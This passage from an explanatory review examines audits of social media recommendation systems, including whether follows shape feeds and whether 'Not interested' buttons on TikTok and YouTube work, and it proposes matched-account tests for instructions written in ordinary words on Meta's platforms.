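By this measure, TikTok personalised about three in eight videos. The method can miss personalisation that isn't reflected in a video's hashtags or creator, such as when TikTok recommends a video because similar users enjoyed it.

Vombatkere and colleagues compared the 40 users whose feeds were most personalised with the 40 whose feeds were least personalised to find out which actions mattered most.

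| Average for each group | Least personalised | Most personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Videos the user liked | 3% | 14% |
| Videos from creators the user followed | 2% | 30% |
| Proportion of each video watched | 84% | 93% |
| Videos skipped within a second | 9% | 11% |

They conclude that likes and follows drive personalisation more than watching does, and that real users' data confirm what Boeker and Urman found with automated accounts. The confirmation is weaker than it looks, because their definition of a personalised video includes likes and follows. Suppose two people receive the same 1,000 videos, and one likes 140 of them while the other likes none. Even if TikTok ignores likes completely, the first person's feed will probably contain more "personalised" videos, because there are more liked videos for the others to match.

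The causation could also be reversed, since people like more videos when the feed suits them. TikTok's files don't separate the For You feed from other ways of reaching a video, so some of the videos from followed creators may not have been recommendations. The donated histories are good evidence that much of a real feed has no visible link to the user's past actions, but they don't reliably show whether a like affects recommendations more than watching a video to the end.

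TikTok also shows users a short explanation of why it recommended a video. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou audited these explanations in 2024 with automated accounts that liked, shared, followed or did nothing. According to Mosnar and colleagues, many explanations in this audit were generic, such as that the video was popular in the user's country, and others mentioned things the account had never done, such as commenting on a similar video.

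A generic explanation of why TikTok recommended a video may be true, since TikTok does show new users popular videos. But an explanation that cites a comment the user never made is false, whatever the real reason for the recommendation. A message like "because you follow this kind of account" is therefore not reliable evidence that a follow affected the feed, and users who rely on such messages to decide which signals to send may be wasting their effort.

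### How much of the feed comes from followed accounts

For many users, the simplest test of a follow is whether they see posts from the accounts they chose. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reports that only 20% of the posts in X's For You feed came from followed accounts. The study measured this in early 2025 with two automated accounts in Germany that followed 64 politicians between them, so the share may be quite different for someone who follows 500 friends and hobbyists. Habib and colleagues write that, according to Twitter's 2023 documents, the company aimed for a roughly equal mix of posts from followed and other accounts.

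A followed account's post also competes with many others. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examines the code X published in 2025, the software gathered about 1,700 candidate posts each time a user opened the feed. A user who read 50 posts saw about 3% of the candidates.

Results can vary considerably depending on how reposts are counted. On Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (2026) analysed 173 million interactions and found that 62% involved an author the user already followed. Another 12% involved a stranger's post that a followed account had reposted, so follows account for either 62% or 75% of the interactions, depending on whether those reposts are included. These figures cover posts people reacted to, not everything they saw, so they can't be compared directly with the 20% on X.

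An average share can also hide which followed accounts the ranking favours. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared volunteers' feeds with the posts of the accounts they followed. The ranking favoured followed accounts from the user's own community, as well as emotional and toxic posts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which also covers Twitter before it became X, compared the political leaning of the accounts in each person's ranked feed with that of the accounts the person followed. Left-leaning accounts made up a smaller share of the feed than of the followed accounts, and right-leaning accounts made up a larger share.

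That comparison weights every followed account equally, regardless of how often it posts. If right-leaning accounts posted more, they would also appear more often in a chronological feed. A fairer comparison would weight each account by the number of posts it published.

The German audit did account for how much politicians posted. Politicians from the far-right AfD wrote 15% of the politicians' posts but about 38% of those shown in the For You feeds. The test accounts didn't follow most of the 436 politicians tracked, so this result combines how X treats followed accounts with how it selects posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A tester who wants to know whether X respects follows equally would need to count the followed politicians separately.

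### Feeds also change whom people follow

People find many of the accounts they follow in the feed, but all of these tests treat the list of followed accounts as independent of it. An experiment on X measured how much this matters.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American X users to the ranked For You feed or the chronological Following feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The researchers didn't need X's cooperation, because users could already choose between the two feeds. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment tested the effects of both switching the ranking on and switching it off.

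A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in some participants' chronological feeds and the first 100 in their ranked feeds. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the ranked one. The share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%, and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%. A user who followed several newspapers therefore saw much less news in the ranked feed than she would have seen based on her follows alone.

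The ranked feed also changed whom people followed. Gauthier and colleagues collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants after the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who moved to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The increase was clearest for accounts of conservative activists. Among people who had started on the ranked feed, switching it off did not significantly change the types of account they followed.

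These new follows also changed the chronological feed. The share of that feed coming from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had moved to the ranked feed than for people who had stayed. This estimate is somewhat tentative because only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, and most of them had probably started on the ranked feed.

Switching the ranking on also moved people's political views on several issues in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think the follows help explain this, because people who follow an activist they discovered through the ranked feed keep receiving the activist's posts after they leave it. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also differ from everyone else. They were older and more educated on average. The researchers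 adjusted for such differences but couldn't rule out others, such as a stronger wish for control.

This creates a problem for audits that use the chronological feed as a baseline. Suppose conservative accounts supply 15% of a user's chronological feed and 25% of her ranked feed, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the user then spends two months on the ranked feed and follows some of the accounts it recommends, conservative accounts may supply 24% of her chronological feed. The gap would shrink to one point even though the ranking hadn't changed, and an auditor who measured it then would conclude that the ranking closely matches her choices.

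Researchers can't detect this effect with automated accounts, because a script decides whom those accounts follow. With real users, they can reduce the problem by saving each person's follow list at the start and using it as the baseline throughout. TikTok's data files include the date of each follow, so researchers can also rebuild an earlier list. An auditor could then report how well the feed matches a user's earlier list and how well it matches her current one.

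A follow is still evidence of a user's preferences if the feed prompted it. People have always discovered newspapers and musicians through recommendations, and a user who follows an activist X suggested has made a deliberate choice and may be glad of the introduction. Keeping the follow is weaker evidence, since few people regularly remove accounts they no longer care about. An auditor can fairly expect a platform's feed to reflect a user's follows, but a close match between the two doesn't show that she would have chosen the same accounts without the feed's recommendations.

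## Testing whether requests to see less are obeyed

A refusal is harder to test than a follow because the feed must first contain plenty of what the account will refuse. If betting videos make up 1% of a feed, an account that presses "Not interested" on one of them may not see another for half an hour, whether or not the button works. Kaplan and colleagues addressed this on TikTok's phone app by giving automated accounts a strong interest in a topic before having them refuse it. Some of the accounts then started watching the topic again. The researchers published their results in May 2026 but don't give the month of the tests. They consulted the web pages they cite no later than May 2025, and most of them in January 2025, so the results probably describe TikTok in early 2025.

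### Skipping and pressing on TikTok

The tests covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. Cooking videos are common and mostly harmless, fitness videos sometimes promote extreme dieting, and betting videos are rarer but risky for people prone to gambling. Kaplan and colleagues ran the same sequence five times for each topic, fifteen runs in total. Each run had three phases of 200 videos.

| Phase | What the accounts do | What it tests |
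|---|---|---|
| 1 | One account watches every video on the topic and skips the rest | Whether the topic fills the feed |
| 2 | Four copies of that account refuse the topic, two by skipping and two by pressing "Not interested" | Whether the topic shrinks |
| 3 | One account of each pair goes back to watching the topic, and the other continues to refuse it | Whether the topic returns |

The first account also searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results before it opened the feed. Of the next 200 videos TikTok showed it, 44.5% were on topic when the topic was cooking or betting, and 38% were when it was fitness. For an account that skipped every video, 8.5% were about cooking, 1.5% about betting and 1.5% about fitness.

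The second phase needs several accounts with the same viewing history. Making accounts behave alike doesn't achieve this, because TikTok sends each one different videos. Kaplan and colleagues therefore cloned the account that had watched the topic by copying its record of watched and skipped videos to new accounts. TikTok then personalised the new accounts' feeds as if that record were their own.

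To test the method, they cloned a cooking account four times and examined the next 200 videos TikTok had queued for each account, without signaling any watching or skipping. The clones' shares of cooking videos were statistically indistinguishable from the original's and well above those of three accounts with no history. A clone may start with a slightly weaker interest in cooking than the original had, because it lacks the 25 videos from the search.

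Before the main runs, Kaplan and colleagues compared three behaviours on cooking alone, using two clones for each.

| What the clones did with cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 | Topic share |
|---|---|---|
| Watched them | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

The accounts that pressed the button received 84% less cooking content than the accounts that kept watching and 70% less than the accounts that skipped, and their feeds were statistically no different from those of accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. This took about ten presses per account over 200 videos, or a little more than an hour of viewing at an average of twenty seconds a video.

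The "Not interested" button also worked well when TikTok received conflicting signals. In the main runs, the accounts that pressed it watched each video first, which gave TikTok a sign of interest along with each refusal. Scoring by engagement can outweigh a request, but in this test the refusals evidently counted for more, as long as the account refused every cooking video it met.

Results varied more in the main runs. Pressing the button and skipping both reduced how much of the topic appeared. The button worked better by a statistically clear margin in ten of the fifteen runs (three for cooking, three for fitness and four for betting), and in the other five, skipping worked about as well. A user who never finds the button can therefore get rid of much of a topic by swiping past it quickly every time it appears.

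Many TikTok users say that the button does nothing. Kaplan and colleagues don't think those users are wrong, even though these results seem to contradict them. A real person has several interests, rejects a topic less consistently than a script, and may expect the topic to vanish when it has only become rarer. The scripts also developed no new interest to replace the old one, so someone who loses interest in cooking and discovers gardening might shift her feed faster than they did.

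### When the account starts watching again

In the third phase, Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the account that had resumed watching a topic received significantly more of it than its partner account, which was still refusing the topic.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

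The topic came back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not interested". According to the paper's abstract, the unwanted topic comes to dominate many accounts' feeds again. That fairly describes the accounts that skipped, but by this measure the topic did not come back for two-thirds of those that used the button.

The measure can miss smaller relapses. Suppose the account that is still refusing cooking gets 10 cooking videos out of 200. By the test Kaplan and colleagues used, its partner would need about 25 to count as having relapsed, so a feed in which cooking had doubled would go down as a success for the button. (The test also treats each video as an independent draw, which makes gaps look more certain than they are.)

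The counts can't establish that pressing the button affects TikTok's recommendations for longer than skipping does, because an account can only go back to watching cooking if TikTok still shows it some. At the rates in the cooking test, an account that had skipped would see about 32 cooking videos in its next 200, and one that had pressed the button would see about 10, so the first would have about three times as many chances to show a renewed interest. Kaplan and colleagues kept the second phase to 200 videos partly so that the refusals wouldn't leave accounts with nothing to watch in the third. Relapses may have been rarer for betting for the same reason, since TikTok shows so little of it to begin with. A tester could separate the two explanations by having both accounts search for the same ten cooking videos, watch them, and return to the feed.

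Whether a relapse is a fault depends on what the user meant by the refusal. Someone who rejects cooking videos in March and watches them in April may have changed her mind, and TikTok doesn't state how long "Not interested" lasts. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, sensibly distinguishes soft requests from instructions. A recommender can adapt its response to a soft request to "show less" as the user's behaviour changes, provided users know that it will. Pausing a topic for a month or removing it is an instruction, which should hold until the month is over or the user deliberately changes it. TikTok has no button that clearly gives such an instruction for a topic.

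Watching is also poor evidence that someone has withdrawn a request. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) notes that in KuaiRand, a public dataset of reactions to short videos, people sometimes flagged a video as unwanted even though they had watched it for a long time. Participants in a Mozilla study said they didn't want YouTube to recommend certain videos again, including "guilty pleasures" they had watched, clickbait they had fallen for and videos they had clicked by accident.

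The test doesn't show how much watching it takes to bring a topic back, because the relapsing accounts watched every video on the topic that TikTok offered them. Someone trying to give up betting might lapse only briefly, so it matters whether a single video is enough. Testers could find out by having clones watch one, three or ten betting videos after the same series of refusals.

### Single presses by YouTube volunteers, 2021–22

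Two earlier audits of YouTube's buttons appear to reach opposite conclusions. Both are more than four years old, so they are better evidence about how to test whether a platform obeys requests to see less than about how YouTube works now.

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports an experiment with volunteers who installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and randomly assigned each person to a group. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", a request to remove the video from the viewing history, or, for the control group, nothing. The volunteers chose what to reject and otherwise used YouTube as usual, so on average the groups differed only in what YouTube received.

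Mozilla analysed data from 22,722 participants, collected between 2 December 2021 and 26 June 2022. Only 6,147 of them ever rejected a video, so the sample for this question was smaller, with roughly 1,200 people in each of the five groups that could reject videos.

Mozilla paired each video a person rejected with the videos YouTube recommended to them afterwards. If the two videos in a pair were too similar, Mozilla counted the recommendation as bad. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs, and software trained on their judgements estimated the similarity of the rest.

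| What the button sent | Bad recommendations prevented, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

These percentages come from the pairs that people judged. Mozilla had used software to pick most of those pairs, so they contained far more close matches than a random sample would. Across all of the control group's pairs, only about 2.3% were bad. If the same reductions applied across all pairs, 23 bad pairs in every thousand would fall to about 20 with "Not interested" and 13 with "Don't recommend channel".

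Some of the matches are more convincing than others. One person rejected a list of frightening endings to horror films and then got a list of frightening opening scenes from the same channel. Another rejected a Fox News clip of Tucker Carlson discussing Justin Trudeau and then got a clip of him discussing transgender people. The second Carlson clip is a bad recommendation if the viewer was tired of Carlson, but not if she was tired of Canadian politics.

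"Don't recommend channel" allows a stricter check, since YouTube should stop recommending any videos from the rejected channel. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group came from the same channel as the rejected video. Among people whose button sent "Don't recommend channel", the figure was about 0.1%, so the option stopped most of these recommendations but not all. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some people had since searched for the channel and watched it, though it doubted that this explained every case.

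Many participants felt that rejected material gradually returned. Mozilla's website gives the example of a person who removed a video about a grandmother eating raw cookie dough from their history. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of medical horror stories with almost the same title, and at one point the removed video itself. But across the data as a whole, the controls were about equally effective within a week of the rejection, within four weeks and later. Bad recommendations became rarer with time in every group, perhaps because YouTube gradually gives less weight to old interests.

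### Repeated presses by automated accounts, August 2022

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same buttons with automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, opposition to religion, the American political left or the American political right. It then repeated one strategy 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten beside a video, before and after.

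The accounts using "Not interested" loaded the homepage, looked for a video from a list of channels on the topic, and pressed the button on the first one they found. If they found none, they only refreshed the page, so they pressed the button at most 40 times, and probably fewer. The table gives the average change in the topic's share across the four topics.

| Strategy | Homepage | Beside a video |
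|---|---|---|
| Only refresh the homepage | +32% | −2% |
| Watch politically neutral news | −38% | −1% |
| Dislike recommended videos | −30% | −17% |
| Dislike videos already watched | −45% | +24% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | −2% |
| Delete watched videos from the history | −77% | −20% |
| "Not interested" | −88% | −9% |

On the homepage, "Not interested" reduced the alt-right's share from 18% to 0%, opposition to religion from 42% to 2%, the political right from 26% to 2% and the political left from 28% to 10%. Each share comes from only 50 recommendations, ten for each of five accounts, so the fall from 42% to 2% is a fall from 21 videos to one. An effect this large and consistent is unlikely to be luck, but the overall reduction of 88% could easily have come out several points higher or lower.

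"Don't recommend channel" removed almost all recommendations from the channels an account had rejected, which afterwards made up no more than 2% of its homepage. But YouTube filled the space partly with other channels on the same topic. These still supplied 16% to 24% of the recommendations, compared with 0% to 10% after "Not interested". The channel button therefore suits users who want to avoid one presenter, but "Not interested" worked much better for avoiding a subject.

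None of the strategies had a statistically clear effect on the recommendations beside a video. Liu and colleagues always collected these beside the same video, which was on the unwanted topic, and YouTube seems to choose them largely to match whatever is playing. An earlier audit reduced conspiracy videos in this position by watching videos that debunked them. But Liu and colleagues point out that the audit took its first measurement beside a video promoting the theory and its second beside one debunking it, so the difference in what was playing may explain that result too. Mozilla also found that the controls its volunteers used were somewhat less effective beside videos than on the homepage.

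### How 11% and 88% can both be right

Mozilla found that "Not interested" prevented 11% of bad recommendations, and two months later Liu and colleagues found that it removed 88% of recommendations on a topic. The two audits differed enough in what they tested to explain the gap, although YouTube could also have changed in between.

| | Mozilla | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Presses | About five per person who rejected anything, on any subject | Up to 40, all on one topic |
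| What should disappear | Videos similar to each rejected one | Videos from channels on the topic |
| Who pressed | Volunteers who went on watching what they liked | Scripts that watched nothing else |
| Where the tester looked | Homepage and beside videos | Homepage |
| When the tester looked | Any time afterwards, even months | Right after the last attempt |

The number of presses could account for most of the difference on its own. Suppose each press removes 11% of whatever remains of a topic, so that 89% survives. After 18 presses, the surviving share is

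0.89¹⁸ = 0.12

which is a reduction of 88%. Nobody has shown that presses add up in this way, and the match with Liu's figure is partly luck. But the sum shows that a button can be nearly useless to someone who presses it once and very effective for someone who presses it every time.

Repeated rejections also make it easier for the system to infer what the rejected videos have in common. A single rejection is ambiguous, but after twenty rejections of videos from different left-wing channels, the videos' politics is the obvious explanation. Mozilla's volunteers could reject a horror film list and, days later, a war video, which gave YouTube only one example of each.

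Volunteers' behavior between button presses probably matters too. Someone who rejected a Carlson clip might watch another that evening, which would give YouTube a reason to recommend more. Volunteers in any group could also use YouTube's own buttons, which would make the groups more alike. The scripts did neither, so they resemble the TikTok accounts that kept rejecting cooking videos. At least some of Mozilla's volunteers must have behaved more like the accounts that went back to watching them.

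The audits' results are much closer for "Don't recommend channel", with reductions of 43% and 49%. This may be a coincidence, since the audits measured reductions so differently. Another possible explanation is that a channel ban works mostly as a fixed rule, while "Not interested" is a weak signal that needs to be repeated.

Liu's result is more useful to a user with an unwanted topic on her homepage, because it shows what the button can do if she keeps pressing it. Mozilla's better reflects what people get from the button in practice. An audit could measure both by asking volunteers to choose one topic, randomly assigning them to press the button once, five times or every time the topic appears, and following their feeds for a month.

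### YouTube's reply to Mozilla

YouTube rejected Mozilla's conclusions in September 2022. Its spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, told Gizmodo that the company's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. She added that the report didn't take into account how YouTube's systems work. According to Mezha.Media, she also objected to what Mozilla considered similar videos, saying that "Not interested" removes a particular video and "Don't recommend channel" removes a particular channel.

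Part of this defence is fair, and Mozilla concedes in its notes on method that a single rejection perhaps shouldn't suppress a topic for good. Mozilla's stronger language also warrants care because, as Tubefilter (2022) points out, the volunteers were not necessarily representative and Mozilla's Firefox competes with Chrome, the browser made by YouTube's owner, Google.

But the reply doesn't address the channel ban. By YouTube's own description, that control should have stopped recommendations from the channel, yet Mozilla's volunteers were still recommended some of its videos.

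The effect of "Not interested" also fits badly with the narrow reading that it removes only the video in question. When Liu's accounts used it, most of the topic disappeared, including channels they had never rejected. The accounts using "Don't recommend channel" went on receiving videos from other channels on the same topic. In the month before YouTube said that its controls don't filter out viewpoints, persistent use of one of them had removed all alt-right content from five accounts' homepages. YouTube may not have designed the button to do this, but it was evidently using the presses to infer what else a person wouldn't want.

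Google's help pages also suggest that pressing "Not interested" does more than hide one video. In *Manage your recommendations & search results*, as it stood in April 2026, Google writes that this feedback "may be used to tune your recommendations". On another page, *Remove recommended content from Home*, it invites users who press the button to say whether they have already seen the video or don't like it, so that it can customise what they get. Google would have no need to ask for a reason if the button only hid that video.

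Users take the button to mean more than that. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people try to shape their recommendations, found that 21 participants had used "Not interested", more than had used any other deliberate form of feedback. They pressed it to tell the system that they didn't want similar content in future.

Liu and colleagues share some of the worry about echo chambers, warning that people could use effective controls to shut out opposing views. That is a reasonable argument for making requests to see less political content weaken over time, or for warning users about what they are excluding. But it doesn't apply to someone who wants fewer horror clips or medical scares, and it doesn't justify leaving people unsure what a button does. Mozilla suggested labels that describe the button's effect, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic", rather than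 a feeling. With such a label, YouTube and its critics would at least agree on what to count when testing whether the button works.

### Whether people find the controls

YouTube's "Not interested" button removes 88% of a topic, but it only helps users who know about it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and weighted the answers by age and gender to match American users in general. From 258 usable answers, they estimated that 44% didn't know about the button, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

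| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted recommendations | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The middle column covers only people who knew the control and had received unwanted recommendations, and the ratings come only from those who had used the control to stop them. People trusted the best-known control least and the least-known one most. They rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", which matches Mozilla's ranking but not the ranking from the automated accounts. This may be because people press a control once or twice and stop, as Mozilla's volunteers did. It is also easier to notice that a channel has disappeared than that a topic has shrunk by half.

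Awareness depends partly on where a company puts the button. Mozilla's extension let people reject a video with one click, while YouTube's own controls took at least two. Participants with the extra button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for a group without it. A few very active people made that gap statistically uncertain. When Mozilla excluded everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was clear. Excluding people based on the behaviour under study carries some risk of bias, but the ratio barely changed. People with the button also watched no less, which suggests that a prominent rejection button need not reduce viewing time.

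Mozilla's volunteers also answered a survey about their attempts to control YouTube. About 39% saw no change in their recommendations, 23% reported mixed results, and 28% said the unwanted videos had stopped, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. People with a complaint are more likely to answer such a survey, so the share of satisfied users may be higher in the general public.

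Teenagers now have more controls than Liu's respondents did, though there is little evidence on how many know about them. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the five platforms most popular with American teenagers (YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook) and found nine common types of control. The Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* reported in November 2026 that these controls vary widely between platforms. A teenager who has learned to turn down a topic on one app may not find the same setting on another.

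People may know about a control and still not want it. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) reports a classroom survey of 12- to 17-year-olds who use Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese video apps with a Youth Mode that filters what minors see. The mode works as designed, but most adolescents opt out of it, and the vast majority had come across potentially harmful videos.

Instagram will soon provide a different test. Under a settlement with state attorneys general, Meta has let teenagers in the United States, but not adults, opt out of Instagram's recommendation algorithm since early December 2026 (Bell, 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*). The Chinese figures don't mean that American teenagers will ignore the option, since adults designed Youth Mode to restrict teenagers, and some teenagers may be glad to escape a feed they find hard to put down. But some will probably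 try it and go back. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* found that people who had turned personalisation off eventually turned it on again because the feed had become much less relevant. An auditor should therefore report both whether such an option works and how many people still use it after a month.

### Instagram, YouTube Shorts and resets

There seems to be no public test like these of "Not interested" on Instagram or YouTube Shorts, or of the reset buttons that several platforms offer. Moy concluded that "there is little understanding" of how platforms label content and how the controls alter feeds. Mosnar and colleagues called in 2025 for repeated audits of several platforms, after finding that earlier results for TikTok no longer held. Results from TikTok may not apply to Instagram, and results from YouTube's homepage may not apply to Shorts. Short videos play automatically, so a Shorts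 feed collects signs of interest from videos that people did not choose, which might make a topic harder to refuse.

Resets are the most awkward of these controls to test, because a feed is supposed to change again afterwards. Trattner notes that Instagram says its recommendations start to personalise again based on what the user does next. If cooking videos return to a feed a week after a reset, the platform may have gone back to its old records, or the user may have watched some cooking videos since the reset.

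A tester could tell these apart by cloning accounts. They would build an account with a strong interest in cooking, clone it, and reset half of the clones. The reset clones and a set of new accounts would then watch the same small number of cooking videos. Suppose cooking makes up 8% of both groups' feeds on the first day, but after ten cooking videos it rises to 15% for the new accounts and 30% for the reset ones. The faster rise would suggest that the platform had kept the old interest. If cooking's share rose equally in both groups, the reset was probably genuine. Comparing the reset clones with those that weren't reset would show how much the reset changed the feed.

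The test would have to run for weeks to catch old interests that return late. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete, permanent resets and feedback that has swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but Trattner notes that regulators take them into account when judging whether a platform is meeting its duties to minors under the DSA. Evidence that a teenager's old interests came back after a reset could therefore carry some legal weight, even though no law gives users in general a right to a reset.

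## Testing instructions written in ordinary words

Several platforms now let people type what they want to see instead of looking for the right button. On Meta's Threads, a user can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and ask for more or less of something. The request lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Meta's examples suit that time limit, such as asking for more posts during live basketball games or fewer about a television show the user hasn't watched yet.

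Instagram's Your Algorithm lets users add and remove topics. It began with Reels, Instagram's short videos, in December 2025 and reached the main feed and the Explore page in June 2026 (Сизов, *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом*, 2026). Facebook's version followed on 13 October 2026 and covers its main feed and Reels. Users can edit a list of topics or tell a chatbot what they like. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested". The company says recommendations "will update in real time" (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). Since late 2025, YouTube has been testing a custom feed that lets people change their homepage by typing a prompt.

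These descriptions leave the strength of a request unclear. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the feature as a way to opt in or out of topics, and someone who opts out of a topic may expect it to disappear. But according to Trattner, Meta says it combines Facebook users' instructions with existing signals. A written request on Facebook is therefore probably a soft signal, and a test has to measure how much weight it carries relative to a month of viewing. Trattner wants such tests to run over time, but Facebook's control was less than eight weeks old in early December 2026, so nobody could yet have tested whether an instruction still has an effect after three months.

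### Why a sentence is harder to test than a button

Every press of "Not interested" sends the platform the same kind of message, but software has to interpret a written sentence. If a user writes "Fewer cooking videos, but keep the baking," she hasn't said whether pizza counts as baking, or whether "fewer" means half as many or almost none. A video of someone baking bread and then making a stew falls under both parts of her request.

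Trattner's example, "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos", combines a source with a subject. If the newspaper posts a video of a flood, the feed can't fully satisfy both requests, and the user hasn't said which matters more. Meta uses large language models to interpret what Facebook users write. If two test accounts type the same sentence, the model might interpret it differently for each, or Facebook might ask them different follow-up questions, so the accounts may end up with different instructions.

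The user may also watch what she asked not to see. Her written request could then lose its effect, as "Not interested" sometimes did on TikTok.

A written instruction is in one respect easier to test than "Not interested", because it can specify both a topic and an end date. If a user writes "no football until Monday" and the platform accepts the request as written, recommending football on Saturday is a clear failure.

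### A test with matched accounts

The following test uses the cooking instruction and 40 accounts.

1. **Match the accounts.** Give all 40 the same history of watching cooking videos, including baking. They need the same region and type of device, because the available controls vary with both, according to Meta's *User Control*. They also need to run at the same time, since Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* warns that the models and their inputs change frequently.
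2. **Give one instruction.** Twenty accounts write "Fewer cooking videos, but keep the baking." The other 20 open the same control and write nothing. On Threads, they should publish an unrelated post, because posting could itself affect the feed. The tester decides beforehand what counts as baking and how to answer any follow-up questions.
3. **Have independent judges sort the results.** Save 200 posts from each account the next day, and ask people who don't know which account received them to sort them into baking, other cooking and everything else.
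4. **Measure persistence.** Repeat the count after a week and after four weeks. In between, the accounts scroll at a steady pace and react to nothing.
5. **Watch against the instruction.** On the second day, ten accounts from each group search for the same ten cooking videos, none of them about baking, and watch them to the end. The tester counts again on the third day. Only the accounts that didn't watch these videos continue into the persistence test.

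To check Facebook's promise of real-time updates, the tester would also need a count from the session in which the accounts wrote the instruction. That count should leave out the first few videos, as with X's stored posts, because short-video apps usually load a queue in advance (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026, in *Compass*).

Suppose the persistence test gives these invented results:

| Day | Other cooking, with instruction | Other cooking, without | Baking, with instruction | Baking, without |
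|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 20% | 2% | 5% |
| 7 | 12% | 20% | 3% | 5% |
| 28 | 18% | 20% | 5% | 5% |

The user had asked to keep baking videos, but on the first day the instruction reduced them by 60%, the same as other cooking videos. The system apparently applied "fewer cooking videos" without the exception. A tester who counted all cooking videos together would see their share fall from 25% to 10% and report a success.

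The effect also fades, with the gap in other cooking falling from 12 percentage points on day 1 to 8 on day 7 and 2 on day 28. Whether that is a fault depends on what the platform promised. A Dear Algo request should expire after three days, so a gap of 8 points on day 7 would mean that it had lasted too long.

The deliberate watching might give these shares of other cooking on day 3:

| | Didn't watch the ten videos | Watched them |
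|---|---|---|
| Wrote the instruction | 9% | 15% |
| Wrote nothing | 20% | 26% |

Watching raised the share by 6 points in both groups. Among the accounts that watched, the instruction still lowered the share by 11 points, so the system was using both. Accounts that gave the instruction and watched had a share of 15%. That share would have stayed at about 9% if the system had treated the instruction as a firm rule, and would have risen to about 26% if watching had cancelled the instruction.

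Meta says it combines instructions with other signals, which is compatible with almost any figure between those two. A tester can measure how much weight Meta gives instructions relative to the other signals, but can't show that Meta failed to do what it said unless the company specifies what that weight should be.

### Judging whether posts fit the request

The judging step can follow *BONSAI* (El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a tool that turns written requests into Bluesky feeds. Seven people each compared 60 posts from a feed with the prompts behind it. They rated 70% of the posts as relevant, 16% as not relevant and 7% as posts the feed should have excluded.

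El Malki and colleagues chose the 14 feeds at random, so they could not pick only the best ones. But they had no comparison feed. The 70% figure is a modest improvement if half of the posts from the same sources would have been relevant anyway, but a large one if only a tenth would have been. In the cooking test, the 20 accounts without an instruction provide this comparison.

Judges also need to agree with each other by more than luck. Suppose two judges agree on 90% of posts, and each labels 20% of them as cooking. If they handed out those labels at random, they would still agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes this part:

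(0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

El Malki and colleagues had an eighth person repeat some of the judgements, and they report a kappa of 0.77. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than luck, and 1 means perfect agreement.

With 40 accounts and 200 posts each, every count covers 8,000 posts, which would take one judge about 22 hours at ten seconds a post. A language model could do most of this work. In a related task, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate how strongly posts on X expressed values such as caring and tradition (*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, 2026). On a scale from 0 to 6, its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while each person's ratings differed from the average of the other people's ratings by 1.07.

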